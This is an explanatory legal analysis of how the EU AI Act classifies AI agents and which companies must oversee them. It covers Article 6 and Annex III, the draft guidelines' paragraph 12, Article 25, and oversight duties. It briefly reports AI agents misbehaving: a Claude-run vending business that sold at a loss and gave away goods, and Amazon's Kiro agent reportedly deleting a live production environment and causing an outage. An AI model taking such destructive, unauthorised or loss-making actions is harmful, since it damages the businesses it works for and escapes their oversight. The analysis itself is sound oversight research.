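# AI agents outside the EU AI Act's high-risk categories: who must oversee them

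## AI agents and how the EU AI Act divides duties

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until August 2028. It regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025).

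An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions using tools, with little human involvement along the way. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, process invoices and draft sales emails. Much of this work falls outside the EU AI Act's high-risk categories, and the Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. Whether anyone must oversee the other agents depends on which duties apply to the model inside an agent, which apply to the agent as a whole, and which company is responsible for them.

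### From model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It can draft a reply to a customer, but it cannot look up an order or move money. A developer turns it into an agent by building software around it that holds standing instructions (what the agent is for and what it may do), a memory of earlier steps, and a list of tools. Tools are functions in other programs that the model can call by producing a request in a set format. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software stops it.

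Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, list five features that distinguish agents from other AI systems. An agent breaks a goal into ordered sub-tasks, calls external tools, and carries out intermediate steps without a person approving each one. Its actions change something outside itself, such as a database or a bank balance, and it evaluates the results and adjusts its plan. They consider tool use the critical difference between an agent and a standalone language model.

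One of their examples is a customer-service agent that processes refunds. Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The software passes the message to the model together with the shop's instructions, and the model produces a plan to find the order, check the refund policy, issue the refund and reply. The first tool call goes to the customer database, which returns a €45 purchase made nine days ago. The second searches the shop's knowledge base and retrieves a rule that damaged goods qualify for a refund within 30 days. The model then generates a call to the payment service. If this returns an error because the customer's card has expired, the error goes into the model's next input, and the model may generate a different step, such as offering store credit or opening a ticket for an employee. Once the payment succeeds, the agent writes to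 the customer and updates the order record.

No employee took part in any of this, but the shop could have required one to approve every payment, or only payments above €100. Nannini and colleagues describe autonomy as a range, from agents that need confirmation for every action to agents that carry out many steps fully autonomously. Where an agent falls on that range is a design choice made by someone in the supply chain.

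A loop of this kind can go wrong gradually. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock to what employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts on request and finished the month at a loss. A later version, with better models and a second agent acting as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. These were demonstrations with models from 2025, so they are a poor guide to how often current agents fail. They are more useful for showing how agents can fail. Individually plausible sales and discounts added up to a loss, which someone who checked only single replies could easily have missed.

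### The Commission's position on agents

The AI Act does not define AI agents. The European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help site for the Act, that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model cover them. The rules for systems and models therefore apply to agents.

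The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The refund agent infers from a complaint and an order record that a payment is due, and the payment changes a bank balance. Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent meets every part of this definition. They think lawmakers deliberately created no special category for agents, because a definition based on function doesn't need rewriting whenever developers change their designs.

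Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents are AI systems under the Act, but they doubt that its rules suit agents. In their reading, the drafters assumed that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that responsibility can be assigned to well-defined roles. Each assumption holds less well when a system chooses its own next step and acts through other companies' software. The two groups therefore disagree more about how well the Act's duties work for agents than about whether the Act covers them.

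The Commission describes its regulatory considerations on agents as "only preliminary at this stage". Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described agents in April 2026 as "mainly" having elements of general-purpose AI systems. A general-purpose AI system is defined as one that is built on a GPAI model and can serve a variety of purposes. An office assistant that books travel, edits spreadsheets and answers email fits this definition well. An agent that only handles refunds may not, though it is still an AI system.

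The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not settle the matter. It uses the term "Agentic AI" without defining it, in a new annex's list of codes for the bodies that certify high-risk systems. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Act's Advisory Forum, which has commercial and non-commercial members, discussed agents on 16 November 2026 as one possible topic for its future advice.

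### Two regulated objects and three roles

Building an agent on another company's model creates what Nannini and colleagues call "two distinct regulatory objects". One is the GPAI model, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. The other is the AI system, which consists of the model and its instructions, memory, tools and interface. Chapter V of the Act sets out the duties for models, while the duties for systems depend mainly on what the system is for.

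A chain of three companies shows who holds which duties. A model developer trains a large language model and sells access to it. A software firm builds the refund agent on that model and markets it under its own brand. An online shop subscribes to the agent and connects it to its customer database and payment account.

- The model developer is the **model provider**, because it developed the GPAI model and placed it on the market.
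- The software firm is the **system provider**. A company takes on this role when it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. It makes no difference whether customers pay.
- The shop is the **deployer**, because it uses the system under its own authority.

The customer with the cracked kettle holds none of these roles and so owes no duties under the Act. A private person who lets an agent sort the family's email also owes none, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

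One company can hold several roles at once. A model developer that sells its own refund agent is both model provider and system provider. A shop that builds an agent on a purchased model, for its own use and under its own name, is both system provider and deployer, because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. A company that trains a model, builds an agent on it and uses that agent in its own support centre holds all three roles.

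When the same company provides both an AI system and its underlying model, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, enforces the transparency rules and the bans, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office also does so for AI systems integrated into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities deal with most other systems.

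Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, covers any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when someone uses the system's output in the EU. The Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, amount to a banned practice or fall under the transparency rules. An open-source coding agent that a developer downloads and runs may therefore create very few duties at the system level.

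Dividing duties by role creates a problem because each company knows only part of what matters. The model developer has tested the model but may not know that somebody has connected it to a payment account. The software firm designed the tools but did not train the model. The shop knows which refunds look odd but may have little idea why the agent granted them. The Act partly addresses this problem by requiring model providers to pass documentation to the companies that build on their models. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that such disclosure is inadequate for agents, which widen existing information gaps between the roles. They call the result a "many hands" problem, in which responsibility is so fragmented that it is hard to assign to anyone.

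### Risk tiers and application dates

The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, sets out four levels of risk for AI systems. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation. The second level covers high-risk systems, which carry the strictest duties of any systems that companies may lawfully sell. They include safety components of certain regulated products (Annex I) and systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment or credit scoring (Annex III). The third level carries transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. The fourth level covers all other systems, which the Act treats as posing minimal or no risk, and carries no specific requirements.

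A system's tier depends largely on its use, judged by the provider's intended purpose. According to the Polish news article *Agent AI sam kupuje, rezerwuje i wysyła wiadomości. Kto odpowie za błąd?* on Dziennik.pl, autonomy and tool use do not automatically make an agent high-risk, although they can increase the scale and speed of its errors. The refund agent is in the transparency tier because it talks to customers. If its provider marketed the same software for deciding who may buy on credit, it could become high-risk without any change to the planning loop.

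The Act regulates GPAI models separately from these four levels. All GPAI providers must document their models and comply with copyright law. The Act calls the most capable models "models with systemic risk" and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is one. Their providers must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers, including loss of control. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to address loss of control.

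The duties start at different times. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those for high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* reflects the change.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight prohibited practices; AI literacy duties |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of the model duties; transparency duties for systems |
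| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-generated non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex I |

Lawmakers justified the delay by pointing to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. According to European Parliament Research, by October 2026 the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Further delays to the standards would not automatically move the deadlines. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the legislators chose fixed dates, which do not depend on when the standards are published.

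Article 14, the provision on human oversight, is among the postponed rules and will not apply, even to high-risk agents, until December 2027 at the earliest. For example, an agent that screens CVs and ranks applicants is a standard high-risk system under Annex III. Data protection law already applies to it, but its provider does not yet have to build in human oversight under Article 14.

The gap will last longer for some agents. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system on the market or in service before the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company could therefore launch a recruitment agent in November 2027 and stay outside Article 14 as long as it did not significantly change the design. Developers revise agents often, so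 the exemption's practical value will depend on which revisions count as significant.

### Three questions about oversight

The question of who is "responsible" for overseeing an agent combines at least three questions, and the answers may be different companies.

**Who must watch the agent?** This question concerns a legal duty to follow what the agent does while it works, closely enough to notice when something goes wrong. Keeping a log that nobody reads would not be enough. In the refund case, an employee could review payments as they happen, or the software firm could monitor all its customers' agents for unusual patterns.

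**Who can stop it?** The shop can revoke the agent's access to the payment account, the software firm can suspend the service, and the model developer can cut off access to the model if it runs the model on its own servers. Revoking payment access affects one agent, while cutting off the model could disable thousands of unrelated products. A market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems on the market, has the legal power to order a correction or withdrawal, but usually does so after something has gone wrong.

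The Dziennik.pl article points out that the AI Act is not a complete code of civil liability, and that contract, consumer, data protection and product liability law also affect who pays when an agent causes harm. The company that gives an agent access to its mailbox or payment account also sets the agent's permissions. An internal instruction forbidding an operation may not protect that company against an outsider's claim if the agent was still technically able to perform it.

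Suppose the refund agent pays out €45 several hundred times over a weekend to people who have learned which complaint triggers a payment. The shop could have revoked the agent's access within a minute if someone had been watching. It bears the loss at first, though it may try to recover the money from the software firm. The fact that the shop could revoke access and bears the initial loss does not establish that the law required it to have someone watching the agent that weekend.

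## How an agent ends up outside the high-risk categories

Article 6 of the AI Act sets out how a provider determines whether its system is high-risk. The provider first checks whether the system belongs to a regulated product, then whether its intended purpose matches a use listed in Annex III and, if so, whether an exemption applies. An agent that belongs to no such product and serves no listed use is outside the high-risk category, regardless of how autonomous it is.

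The most detailed guide to these steps is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national market surveillance authorities to follow them.

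Legal 500 reported on 20 November that the Commission had not yet adopted the final guidelines. The Commission had extended its consultation on the draft by a month, to 23 July, and promised to adopt the guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. In the meantime, lawmakers passed the Digital Omnibus, so the final text will have to reflect its changes to Article 6.

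### Regulated products

Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by a safety law in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. Annex I includes the laws on medical devices, toys and lifts.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, redefines "safety component". A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system that serves only user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control does not count, provided that these functions are unrelated to safety and a failure would not endanger anyone. The recitals add that a system does not acquire a safety function just because it is inside a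 regulated product.

A lift manufacturer might build an agent into its lifts that reads the fault log and orders spare parts. The agent acts autonomously inside a regulated product, but it only saves the maintenance team some work. If it could also adjust the brakes, a wrong setting could injure passengers, and the manufacturer could no longer rely on the exclusion for automation. Tool access as such is not part of the test, so access to the brakes matters only because a failure would be dangerous.

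Agents that write code, issue refunds or answer email usually belong to no regulated product, so their classification depends on Annex III.

### The list in Annex III

Annex III names eight areas. Only certain uses within each area are high-risk.

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification, emotion recognition |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or water and energy supply |
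| Education and training | Deciding on admission, evaluating learning outcomes |
| Employment | Recruiting and selecting people, managing work relationships |
| Essential services and benefits | Deciding on public benefits, scoring creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing the risk of reoffending |
| Migration, asylum and borders | Helping to examine visa and asylum applications |
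| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges, influencing elections |

The European Commission treats the list of high-risk uses as exhaustive, and small differences in use can decide whether a system is on it. An accounting firm's AI system for detecting money laundering is not a law enforcement system, because the firm uses it to meet its own legal obligations and not on behalf of the police. A system that assesses the creditworthiness of companies from their balance sheets is also outside the list, but one that scores the personal finances of individuals is on it. An invoicing agent that decides which customers may pay 60 days late could therefore be high-risk or not, depending on whether its provider intends it to assess individuals.

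The law firm Freshfields finds that the draft's examples consistently treat AI as high-risk where it materially influences decisions about individuals, particularly decisions that affect their opportunities, access to services or rights. This pattern helps explain the list but cannot replace it, because refusing someone a €45 refund is also a decision about an individual, yet it matches no listed use.

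According to the European Commission, whether a system matches Annex III depends only on whether its intended purpose includes a listed use. The number of steps it takes without a person and the tools it can call make no difference. Human involvement doesn't either, because having a person review the output does not change what the system is for. The law firm Arthur Cox lists this among its main takeaways from the draft. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) likewise says that a recruitment system may be high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision.

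Adding or removing human oversight does not change whether a system is high-risk. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter reads every CV, while a refund agent that pays out money all weekend with nobody in the office is not. The oversight requirement in Article 14 applies because a system is classified as high-risk.

### The exemption and its limits

A provider whose system matches a listed use can still keep it out of the high-risk category under Article 6(3). The provider must show that it intends the system for at least one of four kinds of task:

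- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for;
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished document;
- detecting patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparing for a later assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions that an official will need.

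The European Commission wants providers to read these conditions narrowly. A system that scores or ranks its input, or even just labels documents "useful" and "less useful", is unlikely to be performing a narrow procedural task. A system that produces a specific recommendation on a case does more than prepare the decision. Human involvement can help a provider only as evidence of how limited the system's task is, so adding an approval button is not enough to qualify for the exemption.

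A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or economic situation. Predicting which people will do a job well is profiling, but grouping them by age or height may not be.

The profiling rule removes the exemption for uses listed in Annex III, but it does not add profiling to the list as a ninth area. A refund agent that scores customers on how likely they are to be lying may well be profiling them. It still falls outside the high-risk category because refunds are not a listed use, so its provider does not need the exemption.

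An agent can lose the exemption when it works with other agents. The European Commission treats several AI systems as one if they work together and their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. It applies this explicitly to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. For example, a recruiter might use one agent to extract text from CVs, another to score the text against a job description and a third to invite the ten best applicants. The extraction agent might qualify for the exemption on its own, but it does not as part of this chain. An agent that books the interview rooms could still fall outside the high-risk categories, because it is separable from the rest and has no influence on who gets invited.

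In paragraph 90 of the draft, the European Commission goes further and denies the exemption to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating the condition about a shared high-risk purpose. Read literally, this means no part of an agentic system could use the exemption. This may be a drafting error, since the paragraph cites a passage about a different subject. Even on the strictest reading, it would affect only agents that already match a listed use, because other agents don't need the exemption.

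A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before launch and register the system in an EU database. The assessment must identify the listed use and the condition that applies, and explain why the system does not profile anyone. The Digital Omnibus simplified the registration but kept both duties. Market surveillance authorities can request the assessment, re-examine the classification and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

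If an agent matches no listed use, Article 6 does not require its provider to document why it falls outside the high-risk categories or to register it. There is therefore a public record of exempted agents, but not of the much larger group that never needed an exemption.

### Intended purpose and paragraph 12

Whether an agent falls under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use for which the provider intends the system, including the context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation are the evidence of that purpose. Misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, even if the provider could have foreseen it. The provider makes the assessment before launch, and whether anyone later uses the system as described does not affect it.

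This works well for a product with one job but less well for an agent that can operate a browser, a mailbox and a spreadsheet, because such an agent can do most of what an office worker does at a desk, including several tasks on the list.

Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents a system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will deem its intended purpose to include those uses, which makes the system high-risk. This applies in particular where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. A ban in the terms of service does not prevent this if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the banned uses. Limits must be clear, concrete and coherent across all the provider's materials.

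Paragraph 12 expressly covers general-purpose AI systems. If most agents are general-purpose systems, as Virkkunen suggested, the paragraph could affect a large share of the agents on sale.

Practitioners read paragraph 12 differently. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reads it as effectively creating a presumption that broadly marketed multi-purpose systems have high-risk purposes unless the provider has taken clear steps to exclude them. It warns that this "may set a high bar", since many providers of general-purpose AI openly advertise their products for human resources, legal research and public sector decisions. Legal 500 describes a narrower rule, that restricting high-risk uses in the terms of use is not enough if the marketing promotes them. Both readings cover an office agent whose website shows it shortlisting job applicants. Only DLA Piper's would presume high-risk purposes for an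 agent whose provider advertises it for "any task" and never mentions recruitment.

The Commission has a good argument based on the Act's wording. The Act includes sales materials in its definition of intended purpose, and a provider that advertises an agent for any office task has told its customers that they may use it to hire people. Without something like paragraph 12, a provider could earn money from high-risk uses and avoid the duties by not mentioning those uses.

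The paragraph may also not survive in court. Article 3(12) refers to uses that the provider has specified, but paragraph 12 treats a provider's silence as specifying a use. Paragraph 12 also relies partly on what is reasonably foreseeable, although the Act keeps foreseeable misuse separate from intended purpose. Elsewhere in the draft, the European Commission insists that only a limited set of uses is high-risk, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that could cover most general assistants. The Commission's reading is therefore easier to defend against a provider that promotes its system for recruitment than against one that has not mentioned recruitment.

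For now, the practical effect is on paperwork. Secure Privacy advises that a provider whose classification contradicts the guidelines will need a file justifying it. A provider can also avoid the dispute by excluding every listed high-risk use in all its materials. This may well be the most common response, because the provider would otherwise have to meet the high-risk requirements for the whole product, even for customers who only want help booking travel.

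### When a user changes the purpose

A provider classifies its agent before selling it, but a customer can later make the agent high-risk by changing its intended purpose. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who does this becomes the provider of the resulting system and takes on a provider's duties. The rule expressly includes general-purpose AI systems. Article 25(1) also covers companies that put their own name on a system or substantially modify it, but only if the system is already high-risk.

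Paragraph 12 affects who has the duties. If an office agent counts as high-risk from the start because its provider marketed it for everything, a customer who uses it for recruitment has not turned it into a high-risk system, so the original provider keeps its role. If the provider excluded recruitment effectively, a customer who ignores the exclusion may become the provider instead.

The original company then stops being the provider of that specific system, but it may still have obligations. Article 25(2), as amended by the Digital Omnibus, requires it to cooperate closely with the new provider. It must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for purposes such as testing. Legal 500 puts the maximum fine for a breach at €15 million or 3% of turnover.

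The cooperation duty does not apply to a company that has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exclusion also supports the argument that the agent was never high-risk. A customer who uses the agent for a high-risk purpose anyway takes on a provider's full duties, with no duty on the original company to help, for software that the customer did not write and may not be able to inspect.

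Article 25(4) might help the customer. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of the AI systems, models and tools inside it to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. It makes no exception for suppliers that ruled out high-risk use, but it is unclear whether a customer could rely on it against a supplier that never consented to the new use.

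It is also unclear how much a customer has to do to change an intended purpose. Rewriting the agent's standing instructions and connecting it to a new mailbox looks like a change. It is harder to say whether a single request typed into an office agent is enough, especially when nobody asked for the high-risk step. For example, an agent told to "fill this vacancy by Friday" might produce a plan that includes ranking the applicants. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may answer some of this.

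### Three agents classified

**A coding agent that deploys software.** A software company sells an agent that reads a customer's code, writes a change, runs the tests and puts the result on live servers. The agent is not part of a regulated product, so the company next checks Annex III. The closest area is critical infrastructure, which covers AI that serves as a safety component, for example in running an electricity network. A general coding tool has no such purpose. The agent matches no listed use, so it is unlisted and the company does not need the exemption.

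Two additions could change the agent's classification. The company could market a version to grid operators for keeping their control systems within safe limits, which would bring it close to the critical infrastructure uses. It could also add a feature that assigns bug reports to human developers based on their past performance. Legal 500 lists task allocation and performance assessment among typical examples of high-risk AI in human resources. Both additions would give the agent a new purpose. Letting it deploy code without approval would change how it works more than either addition, but would not change its classification.

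**An office agent sold for any task** reads email, edits documents and uses a browser. Like the coding agent, it is not part of a regulated product. Whether it is high-risk under Annex III depends on what its provider publishes.

| What the provider publishes | Result under the draft |
|---|---|
| Advertises the agent for any office task and excludes nothing | High-risk |
| Bans recruitment in the terms of service, but offers a template for shortlisting applicants | High-risk |
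| Clearly excludes all listed uses in all materials and promotes only other uses | Unlisted |

The software could be identical in all three rows. The exemption would be unlikely to cover the agent in the first two, because shortlisting applicants involves evaluating them individually, which is profiling. The result in the first row is the least certain, because it depends on the Commission keeping paragraph 12 and the courts accepting it.

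An agent that its provider sells only for handling refunds starts outside the high-risk categories, because Annex III does not list refunds. Then the online shop that uses it needs warehouse staff, so the shop connects the agent to its careers mailbox and rewrites the instructions. The agent now reads each CV, scores it from one to ten and sends the manager a ranked list of applicants.

Recruitment and selection are listed uses, so the shop's agent is high-risk unless the exemption applies. Ranking applicants and giving each a score goes beyond a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The agent also processes personal data to judge how well people would do a job, which is profiling and rules out the exemption, even though the manager reads the list and chooses whom to interview.

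The agent is now high-risk, and under Article 25(1)(c) the shop is its provider as well as its deployer. Once the postponed rules apply, the shop will have to meet the same requirements as a specialist recruitment software company. The firm that built the refund agent must give the shop documentation and technical access unless the firm clearly specified that the agent was not to become high-risk. Selling the agent only for refunds may not be enough, because the exception requires a clear statement, which a narrow product description may not contain.

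### Which agents remain unlisted

An agent falls outside the high-risk categories if its provider sells it for a specific job that is not listed in Annex III and does not make it a safety component of a regulated product. Agents that write code, handle refunds, process invoices, book travel or write sales emails normally fall outside, as long as they do not also assess people for a listed purpose such as employment or credit. General office agents also fall outside if their providers consistently exclude the listed uses. If a provider does not mention those uses, the agent's status is uncertain until the Commission adopts its final guidelines, and perhaps until a court rules on the question.

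Outside the rules on safety components, how much damage an agent could do has little effect on whether it is classified as high-risk. Under Article 6, an agent that can take an online shop offline by deploying a faulty update is classified the same way as one that can only rename files.

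## What oversight duties would apply if the agent were high-risk

If Annex III listed refunds, the software firm that sells the refund agent and the online shop that uses it would have oversight duties under five articles of the AI Act. The firm would have to manage the agent's risks (Article 9), make it log events automatically (Article 12), design it so that people can supervise it (Article 14) and monitor its performance after sale (Article 72). The shop would have to assign competent people to oversee the agent and suspend it if it endangered anyone (Article 26). Because refunds are not on the list, neither company has these duties.

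### What the provider must build in

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The provider can build safeguards into the system where this is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. The measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Autonomy therefore affects how much oversight a high-risk agent needs, but not whether it is high-risk.

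The people in charge must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- They must understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions. The shop's employee might need to know that the agent cannot tell a genuine photo of a cracked kettle from a fake one.
- They must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.
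- They must interpret the output correctly. For a refund, this means seeing which order and which rule led to the payment.
- They must be able to decide against using the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- They must be able to intervene or interrupt it, through a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Stopping an agent in a safe state takes planning when it works in several steps. If someone stops the refund agent after it has paid a customer but before it has updated the order record, an employee may pay the customer again. A good stop procedure would finish the open job or at least record which steps the agent had completed.

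The agent's output is also hard to interpret. A language model will readily produce a plausible explanation for a refund, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) warns that such explanations have no necessary connection with the truth. A record of the tool calls and the data they returned is better evidence.

The provision on automation bias requires awareness of the bias, but a person who is aware of it may still fail to resist it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes how responsibility for dealing with the bias is divided unevenly between providers and deployers. The software firm can put a warning on the approval screen, but the shop decides how many refunds an employee has to approve in an hour.

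Article 14 allows but does not generally require a person to approve each of a high-risk system's actions in advance. It makes an exception for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum.

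### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to use a high-risk system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For example, an employee who notices a run of odd refunds needs the authority to stop the agent without first finding a manager. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months and, if it is an employer, inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

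If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

Gardhouse and colleagues consider these duties weak. They read the Act as requiring the provider to specify oversight measures, but not requiring the deployer to carry them out. They argue that the duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to complex oversight mechanisms, and that the duty to monitor requires only passive observation.

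Article 26 gives deployers less discretion than this. They may organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which presupposes that they implement those measures. A shop that ignored an instruction to approve every payment above €100 would struggle to show that it had used the agent as instructed. The criticism is stronger when the instructions are vague, because the deployer has to monitor the system only "on the basis of the instructions for use".

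In the earlier example, the refund agent pays out €45 several hundred times over a weekend. If the instructions tell the shop to check payment totals every day, somebody has to look on Saturday, but if they call for a weekly report, the shop could comply fully and still not discover the loss until Monday. The duty to suspend might not help, because it concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the shop is only losing money. That duty would clearly apply to an agent that rejected job applicants because of their ethnic origin.

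### Testing, logs and monitoring after sale

Article 9 requires the provider, throughout the system's life, to identify foreseeable risks, take measures against them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, the provider must also test the system before launch against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has defined in advance. For the refund agent, a threshold might be no more than one unjustified payment in 1,000 test conversations.

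Testing is less conclusive for an agent than for conventional software. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, points out that an agent may take different steps each time it does the same task, so there is no single behaviour to verify before launch. Testers can still estimate how often the agent fails by repeating tests, but only in the kinds of situation they thought to include.

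*Article 12* of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article lists specific items to record only for remote biometric identification. A useful log for the refund agent would contain every tool call, its result, the payment and the name of anyone who approved it. If the log contained only the replies to customers, nobody could see that the agent had misread an order date. This duty suits agents well because their tool calls already pass through software that can record them.

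The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and the analysis must cover interactions with other AI systems where relevant. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. *Recital 155* explains that monitoring should let providers correct problems in good time, and mentions systems that continue to learn after launch.

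This kind of monitoring could reveal that the same false complaint leads to refunds at dozens of shops, a pattern no single shop could see. It does not require the software firm to watch each shop's agent as it works.

These duties may be hardest to meet for agents that learn from their own experience, because their behaviour can shift as they accumulate interactions, even if nobody changes their code. Nannini and colleagues call this runtime behavioural drift and conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift cannot be traced cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. If they are right, a provider could not lawfully sell such an agent for a high-risk use once the duties apply, however many people supervised it.

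### Speed and irreversible actions

Agents can act faster than people can follow, and several may work at once or start other agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 assumes people can understand what the system is doing in real time and that someone can halt or reverse its actions, and that both assumptions often fail under these conditions.

They also see problems with the usual emergency tools. An automatic shutdown works only for events the designers anticipated. Restoring an earlier state works only if that state still exists, and it may not once an agent has sent an email or moved money. Close supervision is expensive and removes some of the independence that makes an agent worth buying.

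Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that Article 14 relies mainly on human attention, while control over agents depends on technical infrastructure such as anomaly detection and automated logging. They cite Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which they say deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and triggered a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service.

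A stop button does little about an action that takes effect at once. Unlike an automatic shutdown, it doesn't require anyone to have predicted the exact failure, but a person has to notice the failure in time to press it. Providers can gain time by changing the design. The refund agent could hold payments in a queue for an hour before releasing them, and a coding agent could keep the old version of the software ready to restore. Neither change would help with an email an agent has already sent.

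The complaint about technical infrastructure is less convincing. Article 12 already requires automatic logging, and Article 14 expressly requires that the people overseeing the system be able to detect anomalies. Nothing in the text requires them to do so without software. A harder problem is that the software firm may not know enough about the model inside its agent to explain the agent's failures.

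### How people supervise agents in practice

The most detailed figures on supervision come from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents in Claude Code and through the company's public programming interface. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default.

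New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. For users with at least 750 sessions, the share is over 40%, according to a summary of the study on the website jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

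These trends are compatible if experienced users stop approving individual steps and intervene when something looks wrong. Anthropic cautions that part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users adjusting the product to preferences they already had. The figures also don't measure whether people interrupted at the right moments.

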